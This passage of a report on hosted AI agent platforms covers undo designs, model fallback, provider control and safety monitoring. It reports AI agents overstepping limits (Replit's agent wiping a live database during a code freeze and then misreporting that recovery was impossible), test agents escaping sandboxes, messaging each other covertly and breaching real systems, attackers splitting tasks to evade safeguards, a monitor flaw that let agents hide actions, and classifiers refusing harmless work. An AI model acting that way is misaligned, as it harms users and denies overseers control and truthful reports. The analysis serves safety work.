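| Ledger row | Post a correcting entry of –$500 | Open to a compensating action | The total is still $500 too high |
| Email | Ask the supplier to delete it | Irreversible | The supplier still has the spreadsheet |
| Payment | Ask for a refund, or deduct $500 from the next payment | Open to a compensating action | The supplier still has the $500 |

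Restoring the file is the only remedy that needs nothing outside the sandbox. Reverting the commit is nearly as easy, unless the payment program has already run with the new code and overpaid somebody else. Recovering the $500 depends on the supplier's cooperation. The spreadsheet is the worst problem because the supplier can't unlearn its competitors' terms, even though sending it took one tool call and moved no money.

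Resuming a session does not undo anything the agent did outside it, because the new harness only continues from the last event in the log. Anthropic uses "rewinding" a few events to mean only that the model rereads an earlier part of the log. Removing the last five events from the log would make matters worse if they included a payment, because the agent would have no record of it and might pay again.

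The log still helps with the repair because it lists the calls whose effects the company has to reverse or offset. The company should first check that list against the outside systems. OpenAI similarly advises customers to check what happened after a failed request before they retry it.

### Sagas

Database researchers studied this problem long before there were AI agents. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, a database often locks the data involved, so a transaction that lasts for hours can hold up everybody else. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a solution in *Sagas* (1987). They split the long transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction for each step (C1 for T1, and so on) in case a later step fails. The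 system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

- Every step succeeds: T1, T2, …, Tn.
- The first *j* steps succeed and the system compensates for them in reverse order: T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

If the payment service had refused the accounts agent's fifth step, the company would have sent the supplier a correction, corrected the ledger, cancelled the commit and restored the file, in that order.

Compensation sometimes means adjusting the current value instead of restoring the old one. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, one step reserves a seat on a flight. Its compensating transaction has to subtract one reservation from the current total instead of restoring the old total, because other passengers may have booked since. The same applies to the ledger. If a genuine $200 invoice arrives overnight, the row goes from $10,000 to $10,200. Subtracting $500 gives the correct total of $9,700, while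 restoring the old figure of $9,500 would erase the new invoice.

A drawback of sagas is that other people can see and act on the early steps before the series is complete, so the order of the steps matters. The accounts agent emailed the supplier before it paid, so a refused payment would have left the supplier expecting money. A better design checks everything else first and puts the steps that are hardest to undo at the end.

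The session guides from Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe a way to attach a compensating action to a tool call. A customer can build one with custom tools, for example by pairing a payment function with one that requests a refund. But a saga starts compensating actions when a step fails, and all five of the accounts agent's steps succeeded, so nothing would have started the compensation until the accountant noticed the mistake.

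### Undo systems for agents

Shishir Patil, Tianjun Zhang, Vivian Fang and colleagues (2024) applied similar ideas to language models in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the action beforehand. Their system therefore runs the action, shows the user what happened, and lets the user keep or undo it, which they call "post-facto validation". This could help the engineer who has to approve an installation command without seeing the list of packages, because she could look at what the command installed.

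The approach needs a reliable undo. GoEX uses version control for files and the database's own transactions for data. For web services, it can ask a model to write a call that reverses the original call, but the model may get that wrong too. Where no undo exists, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", restricting in advance how much harm the action can do.

Their argument fits the first three of the accounts agent's actions better than the last two. The supplier may have read an email before anyone checks it. The company could hold the email in an outbox for an hour, which would let the accountant cancel it if she checks within that time.

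Boyang Yan (2025) tested automatic undo in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*. Yan's system filtered an agent's commands before they ran and took a snapshot of its files so that it could restore them after a failure. In tests with a small language model, the filter caught all the high-risk commands and every restoration worked. The protection added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5%, to each transaction. Restoring a snapshot is routine once something has detected the failure, so the perfect restoration rate is less surprising than it sounds.

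In *STRATUS*, Yinfang Chen, Jiaqi Pan, Jackson Clark and colleagues (2025) tested undo on a harder task, using agents that repair faults in cloud systems. If a repair makes the system worse, STRATUS undoes it and tries another. On two benchmark suites, AIOpsLab and ITBench, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. Undo may therefore make agents more capable as well as safer, because they can try a repair and reverse it if it makes things worse. But STRATUS also differed from the earlier agents in other ways, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to undo.

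Both studies concern files and computer systems, which a program can return to an earlier state. Their success rates don't apply to payments and emails, because fixing those depends on other people.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent deleting live data happened in July 2025 at Replit, which hosts a coding agent along with the applications and databases the agent builds. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and posting about his progress on X. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

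When Lemkin questioned the agent, it called the deletion a catastrophic failure and wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty query results. This explanation, like the thinking text in a session log, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one anyway and reported that it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and that users could restore a project's entire state with one click. He also wrote that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which may explain its wrong answer. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or overwritten something he needed for the recovery. A customer in his position should check with the company that keeps the backups rather than rely on the agent's answer.

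The data could be recovered because Replit ran the database as well as the agent. If an agent on Anthropic's or OpenAI's platform deleted a customer's own database through an MCP connection, the provider would have no copy to restore, so recovery would depend on the customer's backups.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, started work on a staging environment for testing changes, and made its agent search the company's documentation. It also announced a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without letting the agent touch the code. Most of these changes restrict the agent rather than make damage easier to undo. With separate databases, an agent that runs the same command during development deletes only test data.

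## What can the provider change or withdraw after deployment?

Replit could change how its agent worked for every user because Replit ran the agent. Providers of hosted agent platforms have the same power, and can revise the harness, use a different model to answer a request, rewrite the rules of use or close a service. A customer can keep some parts of its agent fixed, but probably not the harness on a fully hosted platform.

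### Why providers revise the harness

A harness is built on assumptions about what a model can't do by itself, and these go out of date as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets that Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Anthropic expects its harnesses to keep changing.

A change like this can alter an agent's work even if the model and the instructions stay the same. Suppose the build agent tries a fix at 1 a.m. and finds that it breaks the login page. If the harness resets the context at 2 a.m. and the summary omits the failed attempt, the model may try the same fix again. Without the reset, the failed attempt is still in the context, and the model will probably try something else. The engineer comparing the two nights would find the same model, prompt and repository in both.

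Anthropic keeps the platform's interfaces stable but may change the software behind them. The customer's own program keeps working after a revision because it sends the same requests and receives the same kinds of event. Since nothing breaks, the customer may not notice that the harness has changed.

Anthropic presents harness revisions as a benefit, and for many customers they are. When a new model comes out, Anthropic advises customers to update the agent, rerun their evaluations (sets of test tasks with known good outcomes) and release the improved version. Customers choose when to do this and can test first, but Anthropic chooses when to revise the harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents* reported at the April 2026 launch that Anthropic was telling customers to expect behaviour to change between releases.

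### What a customer can hold fixed

On Anthropic's platform, customers can fix more of the agent's configuration than of the software that runs it:

| Part | Anthropic runs the harness | Customer runs the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool settings and permission policies | Customer can name an agent version | Customer can name an agent version (probable) |
| Model | Customer chooses, while Anthropic offers it | Customer chooses, while its model provider offers it |
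| Format of requests | Dated label | Depends on the installed server |
| Harness | No setting in Anthropic's overview | Customer can postpone an update |
| Usage policy | Anthropic decides | Anthropic decides; a cloud company may add rules |

Anthropic requires every request to the hosted service to carry the label `managed-agents-2026-04-01`, and Pluto Security gives the name of the standard tool set as `agent_toolset_20260401`. Software companies use dates like these so they can introduce a new version without breaking programs written for the old one. But a label for the format of a request doesn't necessarily fix how the harness shortens the history or recovers from an error, so customers may be less protected from changes than they expect.

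A self-hosted sandbox doesn't change this, because Anthropic still runs the harness. The self-hosted service does change it, because the customer installs the updates, according to KIberblick. The company could therefore install a new release on a test server, run last month's repairs through it and keep the old release if the results are worse. For a firm that has to show that its agent still behaves as it did when it was approved, this control may matter more than custody of the logs.

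A company that postpones updates may be running an old server with security faults that Anthropic has since corrected, and its old harness may work poorly with a new model. Eventually the company has to choose between keeping the harness it has tested and switching to the model it wants.

It is unconfirmed whether customers of OpenAI's Agents API, Google's Managed Agents API or Amazon's joint service with OpenAI can choose a harness version. OpenAI's customers could run a version of their choice of the published Codex harness on their own machines, but they would then have to do the work they pay OpenAI to do.

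### Faults beneath the harness

Keeping the same model and harness wouldn't protect a customer from faults in the provider's servers. In a post-mortem of September 2025, Anthropic traced complaints about poor answers to three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

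Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the decline, and its privacy controls limited how much engineers could see of the conversations that users complained about. Customers had specified the same model throughout, so their settings would not have shown that anything had changed.

An agent makes many requests in one job, so even a 0.8% fault rate can affect a large share of jobs. If a repair takes 120 requests and the fault affects each one independently, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.992¹²⁰, or about 62%. The real bug was less evenly spread because Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same type of server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none.

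The company can look for such changes itself by keeping a set of old broken builds and having the agent repair them every week, always with the same agent version. If the results get worse, the cause is then probably on the provider's side. The difficulty is telling a real decline from bad luck. Suppose the agent normally repairs 90% of the builds and the set contains 50. The following figures assume that nothing has changed:

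| Builds repaired out of 50 | How often an unchanged agent does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 43 | 23% of weeks |
| 40 | 2.5% of weeks |

A result of 43 means very little, but a result of 40 is worth investigating. A company that tests weekly should still expect about one false alarm of that size a year. Smaller declines could go unnoticed for months unless the company pays for a larger test set or pools several weeks' results. Pooling uses no extra tokens but delays the alarm.

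### When another model answers

Naming a model doesn't guarantee that that model will answer. Many recent Claude models come with safety classifiers, separate checks that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sorts the refusals into five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other areas of the usage policy. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger refusals in several of these categories.

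The build agent could plausibly run into the first category. Suppose a library has a security hole, and the agent has to write a test that reproduces the attack before it can check the repair. If the company uses the self-hosted service with Claude Fable 5.1 and sends its requests to the Claude API, the substitution works roughly like this:

1. The classifier declines the request because it resembles the development of an exploit.
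2. The API passes the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal.
3. The substitute answers. The response contains its name and a marker where it took over.
4. For about an hour, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute, to avoid paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably decline again.

One test may therefore leave the company with an older model for much of the repair. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the permitted substitutes. Either Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 can replace Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, while Opus 4.8 can replace Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 can replace Sonnet 5.5. The substitute receives the conversation, but the API drops Fable 5.1's earlier thinking, so the substitute may have to work out again why Fable 5.1 rejected an approach.

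Developers who call a Claude model directly have to ask for this behaviour. The self-hosted service enables it by default when requests go to the Claude API, according to articles by KIberblick and Vonk, who read Anthropic's pages on the service. Customers can turn it off by setting `inference.model_fallback` to `false`. Anthropic's general guide confirms the mechanism, but the evidence for the default and the setting comes from the two articles. It is unconfirmed whether the fully hosted version substitutes models in the same way.

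Anthropic describes fallbacks as visible, since each response names the model that answered. To notice a switch, though, staff at the company deploying the agent have to compare that name with the model the company chose. Searching the log for the takeover marker isn't enough. During the hour in which requests go straight to the substitute, no model declines them, so the responses contain no marker.

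Researchers who test models have the same problem, since a score for one model is misleading if another produced some of the answers. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, records which model produced each response.

Text the engineer didn't type can trigger a substitution. Anthropic says in a help page about Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results, connected services and memory. An attacker who can add a file to the repository might therefore switch the repair to an older model, which could be easier to mislead, by filling the file with text that looks like malware. None of these sources reports that anyone has tried this.

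With fallback off, however, the refusal stands and the overnight repair may stop there. For the build agent, an older model's pull request is probably better than none, because an engineer will review it anyway. A bank that has approved only one model for assessing loans should accept the interruption. Developers who call the API directly can compromise by naming up to three substitutes they have tested, although it is unconfirmed whether the self-hosted service allows this.

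Fallback also doesn't apply when the chosen model is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance. In those cases, the API returns an error and doesn't try another model.

### New rules, new prices and closed services

The provider can change its usage policy, and customers can't keep the old one. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on 8 October and took effect on 12 November, which gave customers 35 days to adapt. Anthropic updates the policy every year and describes most of the latest changes as clarifications. The changes include clearer requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and new controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. Five weeks is plenty for a company whose agent repairs builds, but an insurer might need most of that time just to get the changes through legal and compliance review.

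The classifiers can enforce some of these rules while a job is running. One of the five refusal categories covers help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts in its commercial terms. Anthropic concedes that ordinary machine-learning work can trigger this refusal. If a company's build agent maintains a recommendation system, the safety classifiers might therefore block a repair for a commercial reason, even though the repair endangers no one.

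A provider can also change what an agent costs to run. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering other companies' agents under its flat-rate subscriptions. PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* illustrated the problem with an agent that runs all night and uses more computing power than most subscribers need in a month. A $20 monthly fee doesn't cover that. Customers of the hosted platforms already pay for each token, so a provider has less reason to cut them off for heavy use. Price changes can also lower these customers' costs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the version it replaced.

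A provider can also close the whole service. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that on 26 August 2026 it would retire the Assistants API, an earlier product that stored conversations and ran some tools on OpenAI's servers. Customers had a year to move to the Responses API, which is a long notice period for this market. But OpenAI offered no automatic way to transfer the stored conversations, so customers who wanted to keep them had to write their own program. A company that keeps months of sessions on any hosted platform will probably face the same task one day, and it is prepared if it can rebuild the agent from copies it already holds.

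### Eight hours to act

Customers control updates to the self-hosted service, but apparently not in an emergency. Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, relays a 13 November report from the technology news site The New Stack. According to the report's headline, customers have "8 hours to act" if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software.

What a customer must do within those eight hours is unconfirmed. Owen works from the headline and points out that "act" could mean three rather different things:

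- installing a corrected version of the server
- switching off the affected feature
- stopping the agents until a correction is ready.

The headline also does not specify what counts as a safety risk, how Anthropic would notify the customer, or what happens if the customer misses the deadline. A flaw that lets attackers into the server would presumably count, but it is less clear whether an agent that behaves badly on software that works as designed would. Help Net Security, KIberblick and Vonk describe what the customer takes on with the self-hosted service, but none mentions a deadline. The exact duty may appear only in the private beta contract, so a company considering the service should ask for the clause before planning anything else.

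One reason for such a rule is that Anthropic can fix a dangerous fault in the hosted harness on its own servers, but it reportedly has no remote access to a self-hosted server. There, it can only ask the customer to fix the fault or require the fix by contract. Anthropic might have some leverage over a customer that doesn't comply. If the customer's server sends its requests to the Claude API, Anthropic could presumably refuse them, and the identifiers attached to each request would help it recognise which ones to refuse. This would be harder to do if the customer uses Amazon Bedrock.

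Eight hours is short for most organisations. If a warning arrives at 11 p.m. on a Friday, the deadline is 7 a.m. on Saturday. Somebody has to see the warning, understand it and have the authority to stop agents that other departments rely on. A bank may require a committee to meet before software changes go into production, and the committee won't meet overnight.

The simplest preparation is to make stopping the agents easier than updating them. Stopping is quick, needs no testing, and would probably satisfy any sensible definition of "act". But the company would have to practise it and decide in advance what happens to half-finished work. If somebody stops a payment agent after it sends a payment but before it records the result, the company won't be sure whether the payment was made and could later make it again.

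For a small company without staff on call, this duty may be a stronger reason to choose the hosted version than avoiding the work of running a database. The company's regulator, however, might find the deadline reassuring, because it means that someone other than the customer can insist on a correction.

### What it costs to leave

A customer that dislikes a provider's changes can in principle leave, but threatening to do so gives it little leverage if the move would take months. The best available figures on switching are for a smaller step, replacing the model while keeping the rest of the application.

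Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, presents VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said that their company had replaced the model in a production system in the previous 12 months. VentureBeat then asked those respondents how much engineering the swap had needed beyond changing the model:

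| Answer | Share of respondents whose company swapped | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks or more | 70% | about 33% |
| More than a month (included above) | 36% | about 17% |
| Almost none | 13% | about 6% |

The last column multiplies each share by 47%. Among respondents whose company had swapped models, 55% said the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The other 45% said either that performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the original model.

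Respondents estimated for themselves how long the work took, and some may have counted tasks that the company needed to do anyway. VentureBeat didn't ask which parts needed rework, why the company had swapped models, or whether it used a gateway. The companies that swapped are also unlikely to be typical. Companies that expected a difficult change may have kept their old model, and if so, the survey understates the difficulty. Or companies may have swapped because their application was already doing badly, which would make the work look harder than usual.

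Marshall's interviews suggest why the work takes so long. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-management company Box, said that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a new model may act differently. He expects the harness to affect results more than the choice among today's leading models, so Box tests models and harnesses in combination. PayPal had a related problem with fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own examples. The extra training doesn't carry over to a replacement model, so PayPal has decided to do less of it.

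If Kus is right, leaving a hosted agent platform should usually be harder than the swaps in the survey, because the customer loses the harness along with the model. For the build agent, a move from Anthropic's hosted platform to OpenAI's would look roughly like this:

| What the company has | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Instructions and skills | Copy the text, then test and adjust it for the new model |
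| MCP connections | Connect the same servers again and store the credentials in a new vault |
| Custom tools | Keep the code, but change how it receives calls and returns results |
| Approval before MCP calls | Rebuild it with the company's own functions |
| Memory notes | Export the text and decide where the new agent should find it |
| Past sessions | Download them as records; the new platform presumably can't resume them |

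The company wrote much of the valuable material itself, and most of it is plain text or ordinary code, but testing it with another model takes work that is easy to overlook. An instruction that made Claude more careful might make another model repeatedly stop to ask for permission overnight, and nobody will know until the agent has worked through many builds. A set of old repairs with known outcomes helps here too, because the company can use it to compare platforms before committing to one.

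Moving to Anthropic's own self-hosted service is easier, but the company has to recreate its agents and sessions on its own server because, KIberblick reports, customers can't transfer them from the hosted service. The company also loses some features, including scheduled runs, automatic notifications to other software, and Anthropic's ready-made skills for Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files. If the build agent starts every night on Anthropic's schedule, the company will need its own scheduler.

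The customer would then depend less on Anthropic's servers, but just as much on its models. Vonk says the customer takes on the responsibility but remains dependent. The customer can send its requests through a cloud provider, which may offer different terms on price, location and data, but it can't keep using a Claude model that Anthropic retires on every platform.

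## Does operation by the provider make agents safer?

A customer may accept this dependence because it expects a specialist to run agents more safely than it could itself. The provider can do the security work once for all customers, fix a fault for all of them at once, and notice an attacker who spreads an operation over many accounts. But one mistake by the provider can affect every customer, and the provider is the main judge of its own product. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from the providers, and it concerns their models and internal tests more than their hosted platforms.

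### One security team for many customers

Anthropic argues that nobody can check every step an unattended agent takes, so the limits have to be part of the system. Specialists have to build and maintain those limits, even for something as routine as the build agent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 companies would each spend four weeks of an engineer's time on securing its agents, or 4,000 weeks in total. If a provider spent 400 weeks instead, a tenth of that total, every customer would benefit from 100 times as much work as it would have done alone.

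In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A company with ten employees can't do anything comparable, but it also has less need to. Few well-equipped attackers would bother with it, while a provider that holds valuable models and many customers' transcripts is worth a lot of effort to them.

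Fixes reach customers sooner on a hosted platform because the provider installs them on its own servers. When customers run the software themselves, each has to install the fix, and a customer who takes two months to do so remains exposed to attacks on the flaw during that time.

But central operation only speeds up the installation of fixes. Somebody still has to find the fault and work out a correction. Anthropic took 30 days to release a fix for the August 2025 routing bug, even though no customer had to install anything.

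### An espionage campaign across many accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group used Claude Code with software of its own, which divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also told the model that they worked for real security firms.

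Anthropic could see the requests for all the intrusions, while each victim had at most the traces of its own. The requests came at rates of several operations per second, which no human team could have kept up, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it judged this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It then expanded its classifiers and began work on systems for detecting such attacks earlier.

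Anthropic detected the campaign too late for some of the victims. It admits that the deception worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but it does not give a starting date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude, so it would have had no direct way to know if the group moved to another company's model after the bans.

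Outsiders have little evidence to check Anthropic's account against. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could have searched for in their own records. Security researchers criticised this when the report appeared, and some doubted that Claude had done as much of the work as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but didn't show the calculation. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to verify its results.

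Even if every detail is right, the GTG-1002 case is weaker evidence for hosted platforms than it first appears. The attackers controlled the software that directed the agents, and Anthropic caught them through their requests to the model, which it would have received whoever ran that software. The case therefore supports letting the provider examine model traffic across accounts, which it can also do when customers of the self-hosted service send their requests to the Claude API. If Anthropic had hosted the agents, it could also have ended the sessions and closed the sandboxes directly. But attackers with a choice would probably avoid a hosted platform for that reason.

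This kind of detection has continued. Anthropic published *Countering misuse of AI* in September 2026, and an index of cyber-threat publications kept by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, lists 37 GTG codes for it.

Operation by the provider doesn't help much when a legitimate customer's agent makes a mistake. If the agent disables a test, for example, that looks like ordinary software work, and only the company that owns the code knows whether it wanted the test disabled. An attack on 30 organisations is easier to recognise because it looks wrong to anyone who sees all of it.

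### One fault, a thousand customers

Central operation also changes how faults are distributed. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a hypothetical 1% chance of a serious harness fault in a given year. They could all run separate harnesses with independent faults, or they could all use one provider's harness, in which case a fault would affect all of them or none.

| | Independent faults | One fully shared fault |
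|---|---|---|
| Expected number of customers affected | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 99 |
| Chance that no customer is affected | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are affected | practically zero | 1% |

The standard deviation measures how far the number of affected customers typically differs from its average. With independent faults it is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so in most years between 7 and 13 customers are affected. With a shared fault it is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99, because the fault affects no customers in most years and all 1,000 in about one year in 100.

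The company with the build agent faces a 1% risk either way, so it has no reason of its own to prefer one column. The difference matters to whoever depends on many customers at once. A bank whose agent pays its invoices twice can sort it out with its suppliers, but if agents at 1,000 firms do this on the same night, payment services and support desks may not cope, and the provider's engineers will have urgent calls from all 1,000.

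Real customers fall between the columns because firms that write their own loops still use the same software kits, open-source libraries and models, so their faults are not fully independent. If *r* is the correlation between any two customers' faults, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999*r*)). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from about 3 to 32.

A provider can limit the damage by releasing a new harness in stages. Suppose it gives the new version to ten customers and watches for trouble before it gives it to the other 990. The result depends on how likely it is to notice the fault in time:

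| Chance of noticing the fault in the first stage | Expected number affected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | about 99 |
| 50% | about 5 | about 71 |
| 90% | about 1 | about 32 |
| 100% | 0.1 | about 1 |

Staging therefore reduces the average as well as the spread. This is one of the better arguments for central operation, because 1,000 firms that each update their own software can't easily learn from the first ten to do so. But staging only works if someone notices the fault early. The routing bug affected few requests at first, and Anthropic missed it. Staging also doesn't help with a weakness that an attacker finds a year after everyone has the new version. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon releases harness revisions in stages.

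The provider may also make faults rarer. If its specialists cut the annual chance of a fault from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of customers affected each year falls to one, but a fault would still affect all 1,000 customers. In that case, a customer could sensibly choose the hosted platform while a financial regulator worried about it.

A gap in a central safeguard can also last for months and affect many conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap affected 133 million conversations, none of which were customers' sessions.

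### The provider as its own judge

A provider knows more than anyone else about how its platform fails, but it loses sales if it publishes the worst failures. This conflict of interest matters even if the provider is honest, because it chooses which tests to run and when a result is good enough, and nobody outside sees the tests it decided against. Its testing can also miss problems. After the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment (behaviour contrary to the company's intentions) as severe as that seen in the incidents.

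Customers could act as a check on the provider, but hosting may make them less able to. A company that wrote its own agent loop has engineers who know what compaction removes from the agent's context and what happens to an unanswered tool call. After two years on a hosted platform, those engineers may have left, and their successors have used only the settings page. If the agent's work then got worse, nobody at the company would know whether to suspect the instructions, the model or the harness. The company would also struggle to take over the harness quickly if it fell out with the provider.

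This argument rests on what seems likely rather than on measurements. Many customers never had the skill, so they can't lose it. Firms also rent storage and electricity without knowing how to produce either, though they can easily tell whether a stored file has come back intact. It is much harder to tell whether an agent has repaired a build well, because that depends on what the company wanted. A company can keep some of the skill by having one engineer read a few sessions a week and investigate the failures. This takes a few hours, and busy teams tend to drop such tasks first.

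### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into real computer systems. The developers or their partners ran these tests, which did not involve customers' agents on a hosted platform. The companies' record on containment is still relevant because they sell hosted sandboxes.

The most serious incident happened in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an internal test escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and communicated with one another without permission. They then broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know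 how significant these signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reached the same conclusion from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and said the events did not affect customer data or OpenAI's products.

An OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. What the agent reached there and which safeguards applied to it are unconfirmed.

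Anthropic reported three breaches on 30 July. In each, a Claude model whose cyber safeguards Anthropic had removed for testing found an open internet connection, because the outside tester had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Office doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have found the breaches. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing, in which it had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

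A customer can reasonably infer that a company that makes a model won't necessarily run a secure sandbox. One developer relied on a single barrier, and at the other, warnings didn't reach the people who could have acted on them. Either failure could also happen on a commercial platform.

The incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, because the test tasks required them to attack software, many runs repeated those tasks, and the models had fewer safeguards than customers get. A build agent making an ordinary repair with the usual safeguards works under very different conditions. It is also unconfirmed how much infrastructure the tests shared with the hosted platforms.

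After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness (the software around the model) and standing instructions, compared with a stripped-down test environment. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from ChatGPT, not the Agents API. It suggests that a good harness makes a great difference, but not that OpenAI has to run it, since OpenAI didn't test an agent loop run by a competent customer.

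Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board were among these. Agents that couldn't finish a task tried increasingly risky alternatives. The build agent that switches off a failing test does something similar on a small scale, so the customer's instructions should tell it that stopping and reporting the problem is an acceptable result.

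A secure platform also can't make up for a careless set-up on top of it. During the July events, an OpenAI agent got into an application that a customer was running on the cloud company Modal. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Modal said its platform and isolation had held. The opening was in the customer's software. Customers of hosted agents can make a similar mistake in a permission policy or a network list.

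### Watching whole sequences of actions

The attackers behind GTG-1002 succeeded at first because each task looked harmless on its own. Providers can respond by monitoring the whole sequence of an agent's actions, and both developers extended such monitoring in 2026.

Anthropic built a classifier for its cyber evaluations to detect attempts to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact review of transcripts to most other internal use of its agents. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works, whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish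 within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitor's detection of that kind of behaviour, so it isn't a fair test. A better test is to have outsiders try to evade the monitor. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, finished three weeks of trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar exercise at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities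 affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

Human review can also fail. When Anthropic's automated checks flagged faulty training environments, reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use.

It is unclear how much of this protects customers. Anthropic built its new classifier for tests, and it is unconfirmed whether the classifier also monitors sessions on Claude Managed Agents. OpenAI extends its rule to all tool use by its Astra-class models but does not specify whether that includes customers' sessions. If it does, those customers get a safeguard they could hardly build themselves, and OpenAI's software reads all of their agents' reasoning and actions.

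### Outside evaluators and audits

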